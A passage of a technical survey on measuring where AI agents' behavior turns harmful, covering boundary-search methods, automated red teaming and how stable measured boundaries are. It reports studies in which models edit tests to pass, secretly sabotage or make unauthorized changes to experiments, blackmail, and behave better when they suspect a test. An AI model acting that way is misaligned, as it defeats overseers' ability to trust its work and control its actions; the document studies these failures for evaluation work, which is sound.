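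|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 0.3 | 0.39 | under 0.001 | −1.4 |
| B | −4.0 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.002 | −1.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.22 | 0.199 | 1.0 |

Both rules choose C. The straddle rule ranks C last because C is already known to be unsafe.

### Why the search runs to the worst corner

In the purchasing agent example, suppose there is no fine, the candidate targets are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the tester has the same two batches of 20 runs as before, at targets of 2 and 6. With the same kernel, the upper confidence bound is 2.4 at a target of 8, 2.2 at 10, 1.2 at 4 and below 0.8 elsewhere.

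The search therefore tests a target of 8, where 17 breaches in 20 runs would be typical. That raises the bound at 10 to 3.1, so the search tests 10 next and typically finds 19 breaches. It then keeps testing 10, because the bound there can't fall below about 2.9 while the agent breaks the law in 19 of 20 runs, and no other target's bound reaches that level.

Meanwhile, the search makes no runs at a target of 4, just past the boundary at 3.25. The 95% interval for the unsafe rate there was 2% to 77% before the search and is still 2% to 66% after 40 more runs. The straddle rule would also try 10 early on, since nothing is known about it, but after 19 breaches the unsafe rate there would be clear enough for the rule to sample elsewhere.

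If the fine can vary too, the search moves toward the toughest target with no fine, where the unsafe rate is 96%. The boundary runs from a target of 3.25 with no fine to a target of 8.25 with the largest fine, and the search leaves almost all of it unmapped.

The upper confidence bound rule is designed to concentrate its tests near a function's maximum. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analyzed the rule's regret, which is the gap between the function's maximum and its value at the point tested. They proved that, for many common kernels, total regret grows more slowly than the number of tests, so average regret shrinks toward zero. For the purchasing agent, the log-odds are 3.2 at the worst corner and −2.2 on the boundary, so each run on the boundary adds 5.4 to the regret. A rule whose average regret shrinks toward zero must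 therefore place an ever smaller share of its runs on the boundary.

Finding the worst setting can still save a lot of work. If the company capped its targets at 2%, the highest unsafe rate would be 3.9%, and a tester with a tolerance of 10% could stop after confirming that corner. This works only if the search hasn't missed a higher peak. According to Frazier, successful applications of Bayesian optimization typically have at most 20 parameters, and almost all work on the method assumes Gaussian noise of constant size. Harmful-or-acceptable labels don't fit that assumption.

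Lin and colleagues search the possible runs of a single task for the worst run, which is also different from the worst setting.

### Bayesian red teaming and the penalty for repetition

A developer who receives a hundred failures from the same part of the search space has learned about one problem. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted Bayesian optimization to find many different failures through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot that is now several generations old, and they counted a reply as a failure if an automatic classifier scored it as offensive.

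They started with a large pool of possible user messages. A Gaussian process predicted each message's offensiveness score, f(u), from an embedding of the text. The search then looked for the message u with the highest value of

f(u) − λ·SelfBLEU(u together with the failures found so far).

Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of a set of texts overlaps, and λ sets how heavily repetition counts. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search to keep the collection varied. Lee and colleagues also changed expected improvement by capping earlier replies' scores at 0, the threshold for offensiveness, when calculating the score to beat. A new message therefore doesn't have to be worse than the worst one already found.

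With a pool of one million generated messages and 20,000 queries, random selection produced an offensive reply 0.8% of the time and the standard version of the search 10.3%. A version that could also replace words in the messages reached 39.1%, and the messages it found overlapped less in wording than those from either other method. Many messages in the pool were themselves offensive, which makes an offensive reply less surprising. After the researchers filtered those out, random selection succeeded 0.6% of the time and the best version of the search 15.6%.

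The method has two weaknesses that matter for agents. First, Self-BLEU compares wording, so it can count two descriptions of the same fraud as different failures. A tester with a task template could instead penalize similar parameter values or similar harmful actions. Second, a search for high scores also finds cases that the judge wrongly scored high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures they found may be false positives and suggest adding human review.

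### ProEval: starting from other models' results

Bayesian red teaming starts from scratch with each model, whereas Google DeepMind's ProEval starts with results from previously tested models. For each question in a benchmark, Huang and colleagues record whether each earlier model failed (1) or succeeded (0). The average across models becomes the prior mean for that question. The covariance between two questions depends on how often the same models fail both, so questions that seem unrelated can still have high covariance.

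Suppose the same three of five earlier models failed two questions. Both questions then have a prior mean of 0.6, and their covariance is 0.3. With a noise variance of 0.1, seeing a new model fail the first question raises its predicted score on the second to

0.6 + 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9.

If the new model had passed the first question, the prediction would have dropped to 0.15. The tester can thus learn a lot about an unasked question from a single answer. When earlier models haven't answered the same questions, ProEval uses text embeddings instead.

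To estimate the average failure rate, ProEval uses Bayesian quadrature. It averages the predictions for all M questions, including the untested ones:

Ŝ = (1/M)·Σ m(xⱼ), with variance (1/M²)·Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where c is the covariance that remains after the tests so far. The next question is the one that will reduce this variance most. Because ProEval treats outcomes as numbers with Gaussian noise, the variance depends on which questions the tester asks and not on the answers, so the tester can choose a whole batch in advance.

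For Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks, this method came within one percentage point of the true failure rate with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the alternatives, often after only one or two questions. An estimate made that early is based almost entirely on other models' results. The sample counts also stop when the estimate first gets that close, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when that happens.

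The saving is likely to be smaller when no model already has results on the benchmark. In that case, a version using text embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine datasets, but on DICES, a set of safety ratings, its error was 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for random sampling. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that, on agent benchmarks, deciding adaptively which tasks to repeat required 43–44% fewer runs than repeating all of them equally. On a chat benchmark where nearly every prompt gave the same result, adapting made little difference.

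Results from unrelated models can make the estimate less accurate. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from different pairs of models, a poor pair could give an error up to 100 times as large as a good one. They therefore group models by which questions they fail and use only results from the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval is meant to decline to give an estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell outside the main group, and on four of the seven datasets it could be run on, the method based on other models' scores had a larger error than random sampling. This is a drawback for safety testing, because the agents that most need testing are those that fail in ways their predecessors didn't.

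Huang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which uses a link function for yes-or-no labels, but it often did worse. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions, its error was 16.5 percentage points, while the Gaussian versions ranged from 1.1 to 12.8. They caution that they haven't established how best to use a classifier with results from other models. Their result is weak evidence against using a probit or logistic link for a boundary, because it concerns averages, where errors on individual questions can cancel out. A boundary at a tolerance of 10% depends on getting low rates right at particular settings.

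### Sampling the probable failure region

To find failures, ProEval takes every candidate that may lie above a failure threshold h and tests the one with the most uncertain prediction. In symbols, it chooses the largest s²(x) among the candidates for which

m(x) + β·s(x) ≥ h.

A larger β makes the search more speculative. For the earlier settings A, B and C, with h = −2.2, only A and C qualify if β = 0, and the rule tests C because its variance is larger. If β = 1.96, B also qualifies and is tested first, as it is under the straddle rule. Unlike Bayesian optimization, this rule doesn't steer the search back to the single worst setting. But it doesn't favor the boundary either, since a point deep inside the unsafe region scores as highly as one on the boundary if the two are equally uncertain.

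Huang and colleagues tested the rule on reasoning questions rather than agent tasks. With 100 tests per search, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions the rule chose from a StrategyQA-style pool, compared with 17.3% of random ones. On school mathematics questions, it failed 30% of the chosen questions and 7% of the random ones. The failures the rule found were slightly less varied than those found at random.

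A fixed pool of questions may not contain the most interesting failures, so ProEval can also generate new ones. It gives a language model several questions that the target will probably fail and asks for a harder one with the same features. To avoid a long series of near-copies, another version first picks a topic, then asks for a question on that topic that is hard in the same way. It picks topics by balancing those that have produced many failures against those it has seldom tried.

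Choosing the examples carefully helped on mathematics, where the topic version found failures in 31.3% of tests, compared with 7.3% for an unguided generator. On the StrategyQA-style questions, the topic version found failures in 26.0% of tests, less than the unguided generator's 30.3%, but the failures it found were more varied. The version without topics reached 40.3% on these questions.

Writing new agent tasks would be harder than writing new questions. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and when the researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand, the generator had answered 90% correctly. In an agent task, a small change to the story can make a previously harmful action acceptable, so someone would have to check what the rules permit in each new task before counting any failures.

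### AutoODD and SEED-SET

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language-model agent to test a system. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which people can rely on the system. The agent builds each test by choosing one keyword from every category, such as a season and a type of weather, and Gaussian processes estimate which keywords tend to go with failure. In a fixed share of steps, the software overrides the agent and runs the test with the highest predicted chance of failure.

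Martin and colleagues tested the search on two image recognizers. One was a small classifier of colored digits, with 100 combinations of digit and color. They had withheld some of its training data, so they knew where it should fail. The search worked much better when the withheld data covered a whole digit or a whole color than when it covered ten random combinations. This may be partly because *AutoODD* fits a separate Gaussian process to each category, which makes it hard to represent a failure that depends on one particular combination. The other system was AirTrack, which detects nearby aircraft, with 1,440 combinations of lighting, cloud, background, season and weather.

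Letting the agent decide when to consult the Gaussian processes worked worse than overriding it at a fixed rate. The agent was inconsistent in what it asked about and sometimes repeated tests. When a language model searches for another agent's boundary, a formula should probably choose at least some of the settings.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses cases where people disagree about what counts as bad. It tests a power-grid planner, a simulated firefighting drone and a traffic router, none of which is a language-model agent. One Gaussian process predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost or fire damage, from the details of the scenario. A second predicts how strongly a stakeholder would prefer those outcomes. It learns from GPT-4o, which compared pairs of results on the stakeholder's behalf.

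The acquisition rule adds three quantities: how much a test is expected to reveal about the outcomes, how much it is expected to reveal about the preferences, and how highly the stakeholder is expected to rate the result. In the drone test, GPT-4o had instructions to prefer scenarios with heavy chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, so a high rating meant a severe test. Only 9 of the 30 scenario parameters had any effect. The full rule found higher-rated scenarios than the first two quantities alone or the third alone. Parashar and colleagues report that, across the studies, their method found up to twice as many top-rated test cases as other methods. They measured the ratings with formulas they wrote to match GPT-4o's instructions.

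Separating outcomes from judgments would be useful for testing agents. If a tester records how much money the purchasing agent saved and which laws it broke, they can later change their mind about how serious those breaches are and relabel the runs without repeating them. But the tester has to decide in advance which outcomes to record, and any they leave out can't influence the result.

### MAP-Elites: the worst case in every cell

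MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, finds varied cases by dividing the space into a grid and storing the highest-scoring case found so far in each cell. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored case, alters it, tests the new version and assigns it to a cell. It stores the new case if that cell is empty or if the new case scores higher than the one already there. The algorithm can therefore alter a failure found in one cell to find cases for neighboring cells.

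Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, applied this to chat models that answered single messages and used no tools. One axis of their 25 × 25 grid was how indirectly a message made its request, and the other was how much authority the sender claimed. A language model rated each message on both. Two more models scored the replies from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and a message counted as a failure if its highest score was above 0.5. Each method had 15,000 queries. The table includes PAIR, an older method in which one model keeps refining its messages to another.

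| Model tested | Method | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 5.3% | 30 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 61.4% | 291 |
| Llama-3-8B | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 0.8% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 63.2% | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 36.3% | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | Random | 9.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 58.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 72.3% | 0 |

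On Llama-3-8B, about nine in ten of the filled cells contained a failure under both random search and MAP-Elites, so MAP-Elites did better mainly because it filled more of the grid. PAIR filled almost as many cells as MAP-Elites, but only about three quarters of them contained a failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled far fewer cells than PAIR but found failures in twice as many cells as PAIR did.

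No method got GPT-5-mini above the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50, which may be due to the scoring method. The score gives equal weight to the judges' yes/no votes and their probabilities, so a reply can't score above 0.5 unless at least one judge votes it unsafe. The result also applies only to single chat messages. *T-MAP* (2026) used a form of MAP-Elites on agents with tools such as email and a file system. With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, an average of 57.8% of the 64 cells ended up with a fully completed harmful task.

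The result of a single search can also depend on chance. Munshi and colleagues ran three shorter searches on each of five other models and found failures in all of them. The searches found an average of 85 failing cells for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77 for Mistral.

They also argue that no defense that alters messages smoothly can remove a failing region that lies far enough above the threshold. They tested three defenses on Llama-3-8B and found no violations of the lower limit that their theory sets on the harm score. But that limit was almost impossible to violate. The limit is strictest for the smoothest of the three, which uses a model to rewrite each message. Even there, with their own estimates, a failing cell one grid step from a safe one must keep a score of at least

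0.5 − 6.75 × 13.1 × 0.04 ≈ −3,

and scores can't go below zero. The measurements are more informative. With a filter for unusual text, 77% of the cells that had contained failures still did. With the rewriting defense, only 27% did.

A MAP-Elites grid looks like a map of unsafe rates, but it shows something else. Each cell keeps the worst result of many attempts, and 15,000 queries over 625 cells is an average of 24 per cell. The purchasing agent breaks the law in 3.9% of runs at a target of 2 with no fine, well within a tolerance of 10%. Yet the chance of at least one breach in 24 runs is

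1 − (1 − 0.039)²⁴ ≈ 62%,

so the grid would probably show that setting as a failure. More queries would mark still more of the safe region as failing. Running each stored case another 20 times or so would separate lucky hits from reliable failures.

A task template also makes the grid much easier to fill. Random search covered only 5% of the cells on Llama-3-8B because few of its messages had the right mixture of indirectness and claimed authority. A tester who can set the deadline and the fine directly can put a run in every cell, so a high share of filled cells is easy to reach and, as a later section explains, is not evidence of safety. MAP-Elites would be more useful for the parts of a task that have no natural scale, such as the story or wording. For each combination of deadline and fine, it could search for the version that makes the agent behave worst.

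### Choosing a search

| What the tester wants to know | Method | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent exceed the tolerance anywhere? | Bayesian optimization | The worst setting found | The size and shape of the unsafe region |
| How many kinds of failure need fixing? | Bayesian red teaming, or ProEval's failure sampling | A varied set of failures | How common they are, and where they stop |
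| What is the worst case for each type of situation? | MAP-Elites | A grid with one extreme case per cell | The unsafe rate in each cell |
| How often will the agent fail overall? | Bayesian quadrature | An average with a margin of error | Which settings are responsible |
| Which settings can the company allow? | Straddle or LSE | The edge of the unsafe region | The worst behavior inside it |

A company that wants to set limits on its agent's use needs to know where acceptable behavior becomes harmful. If managers know only that giving the purchasing agent a 10% target with no fine is disastrous, they still don't know whether they may ask for 4%. A developer who is about to retrain the agent would learn more from a varied set of failures than from the exact boundary, which retraining will probably move.

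The methods also work in sequence. A tester who records every run of a failure search, including the harmless ones, can fit the Gaussian process for the boundary directly to those runs. Failures alone aren't enough, because every tested setting would then look unsafe.

A confirmed failure also gives the boundary search a starting point. Suppose the tester knows that the purchasing agent is over the tolerance at a target of 10 with no fine, and under it at a target of 2 with the largest fine. The boundary must cross the straight line between those settings, and the one-parameter methods can find the crossing. For this agent, it is at a target of about 5.8 with a fine of about 0.52.

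## Whether the boundary stays put

A map of the purchasing agent is useful only if it still holds when a manager words the request differently or the company switches to a newer model. Every method so far measures the boundary with these details fixed. To learn whether they matter, the tester has to change them and measure again.

### Measuring a shift

A boundary is stable if it stays in the same place when an irrelevant detail changes. A detail is irrelevant if it isn't one of the map's parameters and doesn't affect what the rules allow. One example is the order in which a prompt lists the agent's options.

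Suppose a change adds the same amount δ to the log-odds of harm at every setting. With no fine, the purchasing agent's log-odds become 0.8(x − 6) + δ, and its 10% threshold moves from 3.25 to

x ≈ 3.25 − δ/0.8.

Adding 1 to the log-odds therefore lowers the threshold by 1.25 percentage points. If the slope were ten times as steep, the threshold would drop by 0.125 points, so a sharp boundary moves less than a gradual one. To compare tests that use different parameters, the tester can divide the shift by the transition width, which is about 4.39 divided by the slope. The slope cancels out, so adding 1 to the log-odds always moves the boundary by about 23% of the transition width.

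Measured boundaries also move by chance. The 100 purchasing runs described earlier located the 10% threshold to within 1.2 points. Two maps that precise could easily differ by 1.7 points (1.2 × √2) even if the agent had not changed.

### Wording and fictional context

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) held a conflict fixed and changed how they presented it. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. For example, one model can avoid ten minutes offline by sending its company's secret model weights to an outsider. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024, so other models may respond differently.

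The shortest version states the conflict in a few lines and asks for the letter A or B. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers subtracted the logit of the letter for refusal from the logit of the letter for harm. The difference, d, is the log-odds of choosing harm, so they didn't have to estimate it from repeated runs. They averaged d over five phrasings of the question and both orders of the options.

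They then wrote 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and again asked for A or B. The best-fitting line was

d with the story ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × d without it.

The story lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 7.5, fairly evenly across the range. A conflict that led to a harmful answer half the time in the short prompt would do so about 0.05% of the time in the story. A shift of that size would move the purchasing agent's no-fine threshold from 3.25 to about 12.7, well beyond the toughest target in the earlier table.

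The conflicts roughly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean an identical order). If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, about three out of four pairs of conflicts stayed in the same order. The story may not account for the whole shift, because the question also changed, from which outcome the model preferred in the short prompt to which response it would choose in the story's situation.

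An agent's name can affect how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers suggest that a different name weakens the model's link to the character its safety training shaped, so it behaves more like the AIs in the fiction it learned from. Companies often rename the agents they deploy, so a tester should use the name the agent will have in deployment.

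Some changes of wording ought to move the boundary. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the work would be accepted once every test passed. Five of the models cheated in 65% to 100% of runs, by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, no model cheated in 280 runs. The added sentence settled which of two conflicting instructions applied, so the shift isn't a sign of instability. A tester who finds a shift this large should consider adding how clear the rule is to the map as a parameter.

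### Conversation history

Agents usually choose their next action after reading a log of earlier ones. For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which the log already contains three harmful actions. In one, a student has joined a chat offering leaked exam material, paid for the material and used it to plan revision. The model then picks one of four next actions, two safe and two harmful. The instructions were either neutral or had an added sentence stating that the model's behavior must stay consistent with the strategy in the history.

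| Model | Harmful choices, neutral instructions | Harmful choices, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

For Sonnet 4.6, this is a rise of at least about 7 in log-odds, even if its true rate under neutral instructions was 3.7%, the top of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 100. The fictional context had an effect of about the same size on Qwen, in the opposite direction.

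The sentence is not by itself an instruction to continue misconduct, which answers the objection that the models were obeying a harmful instruction rather than reacting to an irrelevant detail. When all three past actions were safe, no model chose harm more than 8% of the time with the sentence in place. An operator might reasonably add it to keep an agent's work uniform, without expecting the log to contain anything harmful.

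Rodríguez Salgado also varied the number of harmful past actions, which makes history another parameter with a threshold. With the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harmfully 4% of the time after an entirely safe history and 100% of the time after one harmful action. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one harmful action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and rose to 76% after two.

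The models made single choices from a list, without tools and with reasoning switched off, so the setup differs considerably from an agent run. Some results also varied without explanation. After three harmful actions, Opus 4.7 chose harm about 70% of the time in the experiment on the number of past actions but 91% of the time in the main experiment, although the prompts appear to be the same. Gemini's rate of harmful choices under neutral instructions fell from 76% to 47% when the researcher shuffled the labels on the four options, a change that should not matter.

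Earlier questions can have a similar effect to earlier actions. Ozer and Nti also gave seven chat models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate k, where a payment A that arrives after D days is worth

A / (1 + kD)

today. A higher k means more impatience. The researchers either mentioned pressure in a fresh conversation, or asked the questions plainly first and then repeated them in the same conversation with the same mention of pressure.

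Pressure multiplied k by 2.8 in a fresh conversation and by 12.6 when it came as a follow-up. To a model with a k of 0.003, $100 in 30 days is worth about $92 today. Multiplying k by 2.8 would lower that value to $80, and multiplying it by 12.6 would lower it to $47.

Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. That is plausible, but they never repeated a question without mentioning pressure, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of pressure coming second. The choices they tested also weren't harmful. Still, the result supports the earlier advice to test each level of pressure in a separate run.

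Adaptive tests need this separation even more, because each result determines the next setting. Suppose every earlier breach in the purchasing agent's log added 1 to its log-odds. After three breaches, the no-fine threshold would fall by 3.75 points, from 3.25 to −0.5, and the agent would exceed the tolerance at any target below the lawful cost. A staircase run in one long conversation would keep lowering the target in response to a threshold that its own earlier steps had moved. Gaussian-process methods have the same problem because they assume that a run's result depends only on its setting.

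The tester can avoid this by starting a fresh conversation for each run and resetting the agent's memory and the simulated workplace. If the deployed agent will keep its memory, the tester can instead start each run with a prepared log and treat the log's content as a parameter, as Rodríguez Salgado did.

### Response format

A model may describe one action and take another. Jaipersaud and Creager kept their 94 fictional scenarios the same and changed only how the model had to answer. The share of harmful responses rose from 48% when the model described its next action in a sentence to 74% when it had to issue the action as a tool call.

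The two versions differed in more than format. The one that asked for a sentence gave the model the stated option to "explicitly refuse or escalate". The tool version offered refusal only as a status called "declined" in one of five tools, and it included a technical note about how the test would count attempts at harm. Some of the 26-point rise may have occurred because refusal was a less obvious option.

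The conflict over the model weights shows how much results can vary within a single case. In the short prompt, the model gave the harmful letter a probability of 84%. In the story, with a choice of A or B, the probability was below 0.1%. When the model answered in a sentence or with a tool call, all ten responses in each format were harmful. The A-or-B question described the action as sending proprietary weights to an "unauthorized outside party". In the other two formats, the model had to connect the harm to a file it could send, which may be why it refused only in the A-or-B format.

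Answers and actions can also agree almost perfectly. In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted a letter as the model's answer to the short prompt, then asked for one of two tool calls, one harmful and one a refusal. The model made the harmful call about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. A tester could predict actions from answers in that setting, but the model saw the inserted answer just before acting, and each tool call corresponded to one of the two answers.

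The gap was much wider in Ozer and Nti's study. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work, but cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. Kimi K3 never chose it either, but cheated in 69%. The dilemmas and the programming tasks differed in more than format, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of format alone. But it shows that a tester can't map an agent's boundary by asking a model what it would do. The AgentBoundary comparisons showed that changing the harness can matter too.

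### How much the agent must discover

A typical safety test sets out the conflict in the prompt, but an agent at work may have to piece it together from several emails. Jaipersaud and Creager built three versions of a simulated mailbox to measure the difference. In the first, the agent could see all the messages, and a note named the harmful action as the only way to keep its goal. The second left out the note. In the third, the messages were unopened and the agent had to find and read them.

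The share of runs that ended in harm fell from 45% to 25% to 3%. On its own, the last figure suggests a cautious agent. To check, the researchers call a run resolved if it ends in either the harmful action or a refusal, and split the harmful rate into two factors:

P(harm) = P(resolved) × P(harm, given resolved).

In an unresolved run, the agent did something else, such as taking a harmless action or closing the task without addressing the conflict. The table shows the three outcomes, calculated from the reported factors.

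| What the agent starts with | Harmful | Refused | Unresolved | Harmful share of resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open messages and a note naming the harmful action | 45% | 32% | 23% | 59% |
| Open messages only | 25% | 33% | 42% | 43% |
| Unopened mailbox | 3% | 13% | 84% | 18% |

Removing the note cut harmful runs by 20 percentage points but raised refusals by less than two. With the unopened mailbox, both harmful runs and refusals fell. Most of those runs never dealt with the conflict, though only 15 of the 1,880 were cut short by the length limit.

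The harmful share of resolved runs also fell, though this result is less certain. It could mean that an agent that finds the facts for itself is more careful. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that they could have chosen other goals and harms, the fall in resolved runs was still clear, but the fall in the harmful share was not. The judge was also weakest on the version with open messages and no note, where one of the researchers agreed with it on only six of ten runs. They disagreed mainly because the judge counted polite requests as threats, so the 25% may be too high.

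It matters whether the agent refused or failed to resolve the conflict, because a better search tool or a more capable model could remove the protection that comes from failing. If every run with the unopened mailbox had reached a resolution, and 18% of resolutions had still been harmful, the agent would have gone from well within a 10% tolerance to well outside it.

The same thing can happen with the purchasing agent. Suppose it finds an unlawful supplier in only 40% of runs and otherwise reports that the target is out of reach. With no fine and a target of 4, its unsafe rate falls from 16.8% to 6.7%. The measured threshold moves from 3.25 to about 4.6, although the agent is just as willing to break the law when it finds such a supplier. A tester should therefore record three outcomes for every run and map the resolved share separately. Where that share is low, a low unsafe rate is weak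 evidence of what the agent would do with better information.

### Signs of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. The measured boundary would then put some settings that are unsafe in practice on the acceptable side. In 2025, Anthropic reported this pattern in simulated workplaces, where Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

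Newer evidence is less clear. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times as a research agent that had objected to an experiment its team was about to run. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, including seven of the 12 in which it mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation and four of the eight in which it didn't. The Wilson intervals for these two rates are 32% to 81% and 22% to 78%, so the data are consistent with no effect or a large effect in either direction.

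More runs would narrow those intervals but wouldn't settle the cause. The experimenter doesn't control when the model mentions a test, and the runs where it does may already have differed in some other way. A better design randomly assigns runs to two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and compares the boundaries. Jaipersaud and Creager told the agent in their mailbox prompts that all the people and consequences were synthetic, so their rates come from runs in which the simulation was disclosed.

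In half of their main programming runs, Ozer and Nti told the agent that a human auditor would review every change to its files. With the notice, Kimi K3 cheated in 43% of runs, down from 95%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75%, down from 97%. The notice made almost no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. These results for individual models are exploratory. The planned test pooled five models and found a fall in cheating that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

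The notice did change what DeepSeek and Qwen wrote in their reasoning. Among runs where the model cheated, the share in which it considered being caught rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. A model's reasoning can thus respond to a sign of oversight without its behavior getting any better, so a tester has to measure the behavior itself.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that proves even less about whether the model recognized one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Such a model might recognize a test and never mention it. The person-fit check wouldn't help much, because it usually misses models that are extra cautious throughout a test.

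### A new model version

Developers replace models every few months, and the boundary can move a long way between versions. Lynch and colleagues also ran their sabotage scenario with four successive versions of Claude Opus. None of them sabotaged the experiment secretly, but they often blocked or changed it without permission and told the team afterwards:

| Model | Unauthorized changes in 20 runs |
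|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The rate rose, fell sharply and then perhaps rose again. Only the drop between 4.6 and 4.7 is too large to be explained by chance. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version of the setup that affects it. A boundary search has the same weakness because its runs cluster around the old model's boundary. Repeating them with a new model may miss an unsafe region that has appeared elsewhere.

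Retraining a model to fix a known failure can make the map misleading. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three test scenarios, in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that avoided these actions. Training on plain refusals reduced misbehavior in the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

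Yet training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Better results came from a dataset in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself faces no temptation and takes no action. This dataset produced the same improvement on the test as the larger set with 28 times less text, and the best overall result in an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

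If developers train on the template testers use for the map, the measured boundary may retreat while the agent's behavior elsewhere hardly changes. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on their own test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Testers can guard against this by withholding some templates from developers and mapping those after every round of training.

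Lindsey writes more broadly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. In that project, AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have favored broader fixes. Anthropic notes that the project didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

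### Keeping the order when the position moves

A boundary that moves can still be useful. The fictional context shifted Qwen's log-odds enormously, but the conflicts that looked riskiest in the short prompt still tended to be the riskiest in the story. A tester could use a few thousand quick answers to choose which scenarios to test in full agent runs, without trusting the rates. Small changes of wording changed the order even less. When Jaipersaud and Creager had the model rank the goals by importance and the harms by severity, leaving out any one phrasing or reversing the options gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.96.

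The direction of an effect can also stay the same across contexts. In the discount-rate study, pressure made the models more impatient on average both in fresh conversations and as a follow-up, although the size of the effect differed more than fourfold between the two. Within the short prompts, goals and harms also had roughly separate effects on Qwen's choices, which the next section covers.

If a change really does add the same δ everywhere, the tester can update an old map with few runs. The purchasing agent's boundary becomes

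x ≈ 3.25 + 5y − δ/0.8,

where only δ is unknown. Forty runs at settings where the unsafe rate is near 50% would determine δ to within about 0.6, and so locate the whole line to within about 0.8 percentage points. The original 100 runs did worse than that for a single level of fine. A Gaussian process can do something similar by treating the model version as a category, like the harness.

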